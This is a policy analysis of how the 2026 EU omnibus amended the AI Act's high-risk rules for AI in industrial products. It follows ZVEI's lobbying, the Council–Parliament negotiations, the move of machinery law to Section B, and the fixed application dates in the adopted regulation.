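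ZVEI also wrote that the Section B approach already works for vehicles and aviation. There was no evidence for this in April 2026, because the articles requiring the Commission to consider AI requirements in those sectors did not yet apply. The corresponding article for the marine equipment law, the only NLF law in Section B, did not yet apply either. That law's inclusion supports ZVEI's narrower point that the approach is legally possible for NLF products, but it is not evidence that the approach works.

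Parliament's ban on going beyond the AI Act only partly limits fragmentation, because it stops rules for products such as lifts and toys from being stricter than the Act but not from being weaker. The clause on diagnostics sets a minimum by making the Section 2 requirements binding. Some differences between sectors would remain, which ZVEI wanted because it hoped for standards that fit each product. But they could inconvenience members that sell the same AI sensor to makers of machines, lifts and medical devices.

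TÜV AI.Lab expected the EU to finish amending the product laws in 2028 or 2029 at the earliest, with the new rules applying from the early to mid-2030s. It called this a gap of 5 to 10 years in the best case. That estimate looks too high, because under the Commission's proposal the AI Act's own rules for these products might not have applied until August 2028. On TÜV AI.Lab's own dates, moving the rules into sectoral law would therefore have added a gap of roughly one and a half to seven years.

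ZVEI replied that delegated acts are faster than new legislation, and that missing standards and notified bodies were already causing delays. ZVEI is right about delegated acts, and DIGITALEUROPE noted that TÜV AI.Lab seemed to have assumed a full legislative procedure for each law. TÜV AI.Lab also described Parliament's provisions as purely programmatic, meaning they would not oblige anyone to act, but the clause on diagnostics makes the Section 2 requirements binding without further legislation.

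DIGITALEUROPE understated the extra delay by calling it "negligible". After the Commission adopted a delegated act, the standards organisations would still have to write standards for each sector, and the first standard for the AI Act itself was almost two years late. A robot maker without a standard still has to meet the law, at greater cost and with less certainty, but under the aviation wording it would have no AI Act requirements to meet until the Commission acted, and the Commission would have no deadline.

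## What the adopted law gave ZVEI

Of the 12 product laws in Section A of Annex I, lawmakers moved only the Machinery Regulation to Section B. In its questions and answers of 30 April 2026, ZVEI had named the laws on machinery, radio equipment and medical devices as especially important for the merger. The laws on radio equipment and medical devices stayed in Section A. The high-risk rules start later than in the 2024 law, but on fixed dates that do not depend on standards.

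### From the joint statement to "Option D"

The Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, dropped the Commission's movable deadline early on. In February 2026 its presidency sent them a compromise text with fixed dates. The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) contains their replies. Denmark welcomed the "definitive deadlines" but wanted the Commission's guidance at least six months before the rules applied. Ireland considered fixed dates essential for legal certainty. Finland opposed adding anything that could slow the omnibus down, because companies needed to know the new dates well before August 2026.

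The industry's joint statement, published by DIGITALEUROPE, followed on 12 March. Its 48 signatories included ZVEI and the European associations of carmakers and the rail industry, whose products were already in Section B. They asked Parliament and the Council to move product laws from Section A to Section B. They also wanted the Commission to propose the delay separately so that lawmakers could adopt it quickly. Their model was the postponement of EU sustainability reporting rules, which the Commission proposed in February 2025 and Parliament approved on 3 April that year.

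A separate delay would have given lawmakers time to negotiate the merger without the August deadline. But the statement ZVEI signed did not specify how long the delay should be or link it to standards, so it was vaguer on deadlines than ZVEI's own demand for 24 months after publication of the standards.

Parliament adopted the merger as its position on 26 March, but the Council did not, and their talks broke down at the end of April. *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie* (Köver, 2026) attributes the breakdown to disagreement over how to treat high-risk AI in industrial products that sectoral law already regulates.

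On 5 May ZVEI wrote that the Council's position fell short. It preferred Parliament's approach but wanted "at the very least" the "Option D" that the Council had outlined. ZVEI did not explain this option. The context suggests that it was a weaker way to prevent overlapping duties than the full merger. It does not show whether the option would have moved any product law to Section B, so it is unclear whether the final law met ZVEI's minimum.

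### Agreement and adoption

The negotiators reached a provisional agreement early on 7 May, after nine hours of talks, according to Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026). Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk rules would have started to apply.

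The rules for high-risk AI now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in Annex I products. The Commission's proposal set these as the latest possible dates and allowed the Commission to start the rules earlier by decision. The adopted law removes that option. Under recital 40, the Commission should ensure that standards, guidance and other support are ready "in due time", but the rules start on these dates even if that support is not ready.

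On timing, the adopted law is better for ZVEI members than the proposal but worse than what the association had asked for. A maker of radio equipment has 17 months to apply the standards if they all appear on 1 March 2027, but only a few weeks if they appear in July 2028. With the March date, it could have had as little as 12 months under the proposal and would have had 24 under ZVEI's rule.

### The industrial robot under machinery law

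The Machinery Regulation will now set the AI requirements for the robot arm with the AI camera. The AI Act still determines whether the detection software is high-risk, but almost none of the Act's other rules apply directly to the robot.

The Commission must adopt delegated acts that add AI rules to the Machinery Regulation's list of health and safety requirements, and those acts must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the relevant technical requirements in Section 2 of the AI Act's high-risk chapter, as well as the articles on quality management, log keeping, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. The level of protection must be "consistent with" that of the AI Act.

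This is much stricter than the wording for aviation. Unlike Parliament's clause on diagnostics, it also carries over some of the duties in Section 3. But it is weaker than that clause in that its requirements depend on a delegated act. If the Commission adopts the act late, the robot's maker will have to follow only the existing machinery rules.

The maker could have little time to prepare even if the Commission meets its deadline, because the law sets a date for the acts to apply but no date for the Commission to adopt them. Parliament and the Council have two months to object and can extend that by another two, so the Commission could adopt the acts in early spring 2028 and still be on time. ZVEI had wanted two years' notice of the standards, but the maker might get only a few months' notice of the requirements themselves. The maker can prepare by following the AI Act, which the new rules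 have to reflect.

The clearest gain for ZVEI's members is in the rules on notified bodies. A body that assesses the robot will not need a separate designation under the AI Act, and the list of designation codes has no entry for machinery. Machinery standards for AI may arrive late, so lawmakers also added an interim rule. Until those standards exist, a maker that follows the AI Act's harmonised standards is presumed to meet the machinery requirements they cover.

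That rule may also help the scanner's maker assess its own product, but only once the AI Act's technical standards are available. The change has therefore not yet restored the self-assessment ZVEI expected from the merger.

The move also has a disadvantage for the robot's maker. The Commission had proposed letting makers of Section A products test high-risk AI in real conditions before sale. For Section B products, the adopted law lets each member state decide whether to allow such tests, and a state that allows them must first adopt a framework. The maker can test its software in a customer's factory under these rules only if the factory's country has adopted a framework.

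The exemption for models already on the market is also less certain, because it covers duties under the AI Act, while the robot's duties will come from the Machinery Regulation. Unless the delegated acts include a similar transition, even an unchanged robot may have to comply with the new rules.

The factory that buys the robot will have fewer duties because the Commission does not have to carry over the AI Act's article on deployers.

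Lawmakers responded to ZVEI's complaint about the term "safety component" but only partly solved the problem. A component now fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Recital 7 excludes, among others, functions that serve only automation, convenience or better performance. This seems to exclude the model that plans the robot arm's path. But the definition also still covers components whose failure endangers people or property, so the maker cannot be sure that the model is outside the high-risk category.

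### Radio equipment and medical devices

From 2 August 2028, the AI Act will apply directly to high-risk AI in radio equipment and medical devices, in addition to the sectoral laws. Lawmakers created a way to remove duplicate duties instead of moving these products. The new Article 2(13) lets the Commission limit particular AI Act requirements where a law in Section A already provides equal or better protection, as long as overall protection does not fall. The Commission must adopt delegated acts by 2 August 2027 specifying which AI systems benefit, which duties it limits and under what conditions.

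Companies cannot decide for themselves that two duties overlap. BDS Bayern's *Die KI-Verordnung nach dem KI-Omnibus* (2026), a guide for businesses, states that product law in Section A brings relief only where a delegated act expressly provides for it.

Medical device makers will probably benefit more than makers of radio equipment. Medical device law already requires risk management and a quality management system, which the Commission can compare with the AI Act's requirements. Radio equipment law gives the Commission less to compare, so the benefit to those makers depends largely on whether it accepts general safety rules as equivalent.

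The law contains some further help for products in Section A:

- By 1 August 2027 the Commission must publish guidelines on combining the AI Act's documentation, risk management and quality management with those under product law.
- Small and medium-sized companies without partner or linked enterprises may meet parts of the quality management requirement in a simplified way. Until now only microenterprises could do so.
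- Notified bodies under the Section A laws may, under certain conditions, assess high-risk AI for 18 months from 27 July 2026 without a designation under the AI Act.

The last measure responds to the shortage of notified bodies that ZVEI described, but it ends in January 2028, about six months before the rules for these products start. It helps manufacturers that seek an assessment early, while those that wait until the spring of 2028 will need a body with a full designation.

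Medical devices could still move to Section B through the Commission's separate health package. MedTech Europe (2026), the association of medical technology companies, had wanted AI requirements in medical device law from the beginning. On 7 May DIGITALEUROPE (2026) complained that the agreement left these devices out despite the Commission's own proposal. That proposal had not become law by July 2026, when the omnibus still listed both medical device laws in Section A. A maker of software that finds tumours in scans therefore has to prepare to comply with the AI Act from August 2028, though the Commission may reduce the maker's duties in 2027.

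### Reactions to the result

ZVEI does not appear to have published a verdict on the agreement itself. Other business associations welcomed it with reservations. Table.Media's *Trilogue outcome on the AI Omnibus* (2026) reported unanimous approval of the later deadlines, but also that industry associations would have liked more changes for industrial AI. *EU Trilogverhandlungen AI Act* (2026), from the German digital association Bitkom, praised the end of double testing and documentation but considered the compromise less than was possible and necessary. ZVEI probably holds a similar view, judging by its statement of 5 May.

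DIGITALEUROPE claimed that the machinery change would save a typical small or medium-sized company up to €600,000 in "duplicative" first-year costs. The joint statement of 12 March used the same figure for all initial compliance costs, including staff and certification. A machine maker will still have to do much of the compliance work, because the Commission must write the relevant AI requirements into machinery law. The saving is therefore probably much smaller than €600,000.

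ZVEI's statements in June were about the other omnibus, on data and cybersecurity. In the letter of 11 June, ZVEI and 29 other associations asked the Council to take more time over that proposal. They pointed out that Parliament had given itself until February 2027 to adopt a position, so a quick decision by the Council would not start the negotiations any sooner.

ZVEI's managing director, Sarah Bäumchen, repeated the warning on 19 June in *Too fast and too short-sighted*, an article written with DIGITALEUROPE's director general (Bäumchen and Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026). They urged the Council not to force its position through before Cyprus's presidency ended on 30 June. They objected to the Data Act's duty to share product data with competitors at a customer's request and to the need to file multiple reports for a single cybersecurity incident. Their only complaint about AI was that data protection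 law restricts the data available for training.

The Council did postpone its decision on that omnibus. AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), an update from a Czech association that had signed the letter, reported on 29 June that Germany and seven other member states had asked for more time. The Council adopted the omnibus on AI the same day. ZVEI had not asked for a slower decision on the AI omnibus, and in March it had signed the call to delay the AI Act's deadlines quickly.

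According to Köver, the European consumer organisation BEUC argued that the machinery change weakens consumer protection because machines whose failure could injure people would no longer be supervised under the AI Act. The change does affect consumers, since machinery law also covers products such as robotic lawnmowers. But national authorities will still supervise these products under machinery law, and the new AI requirements must offer protection consistent with the Act. The change would leave a serious gap if the Commission missed its deadline or wrote weak requirements.

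Under Article 2(13), the Commission may limit specific duties where product law offers equivalent protection, but it may not remove a whole product from the AI Act, and Parliament or the Council can block its decision. BEUC also feared that the Commission could later take more AI systems out of the Act without new legislation, which overstates this power. Still, whether protection is equivalent is a matter of judgement, and the Commission will be the first to judge it.

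The table compares ZVEI's main requests for product AI with the proposal and the adopted law.

| ZVEI's request | Commission's proposal, November 2025 | Adopted law, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt the products in Section A or merge Section A into Section B | No change | Machinery moves to Section B; the other 11 laws stay in Section A |
| Start the rules 24 months after publication of the standards | 6 or 12 months after a Commission decision; at the latest on 2 December 2027 (Annex III) and 2 August 2028 (Annex I) | Fixed dates: 2 December 2027 (Annex III) and 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
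| Failing that, allow self-assessment until standards exist | Not included | Not included; existing notified bodies for Section A products may assess AI until January 2028, under conditions |
| Resolve the conflict between definitions of "safety component" | No change | Narrower definition of a safety function; components whose failure endangers people or property still count |
| Prevent overlapping duties, at least through "Option D" (May 2026) | Guidelines on the overlap with machinery law | AI rules for machinery in the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028; possible relief for Section A products through delegated acts due by 2 August 2027 |
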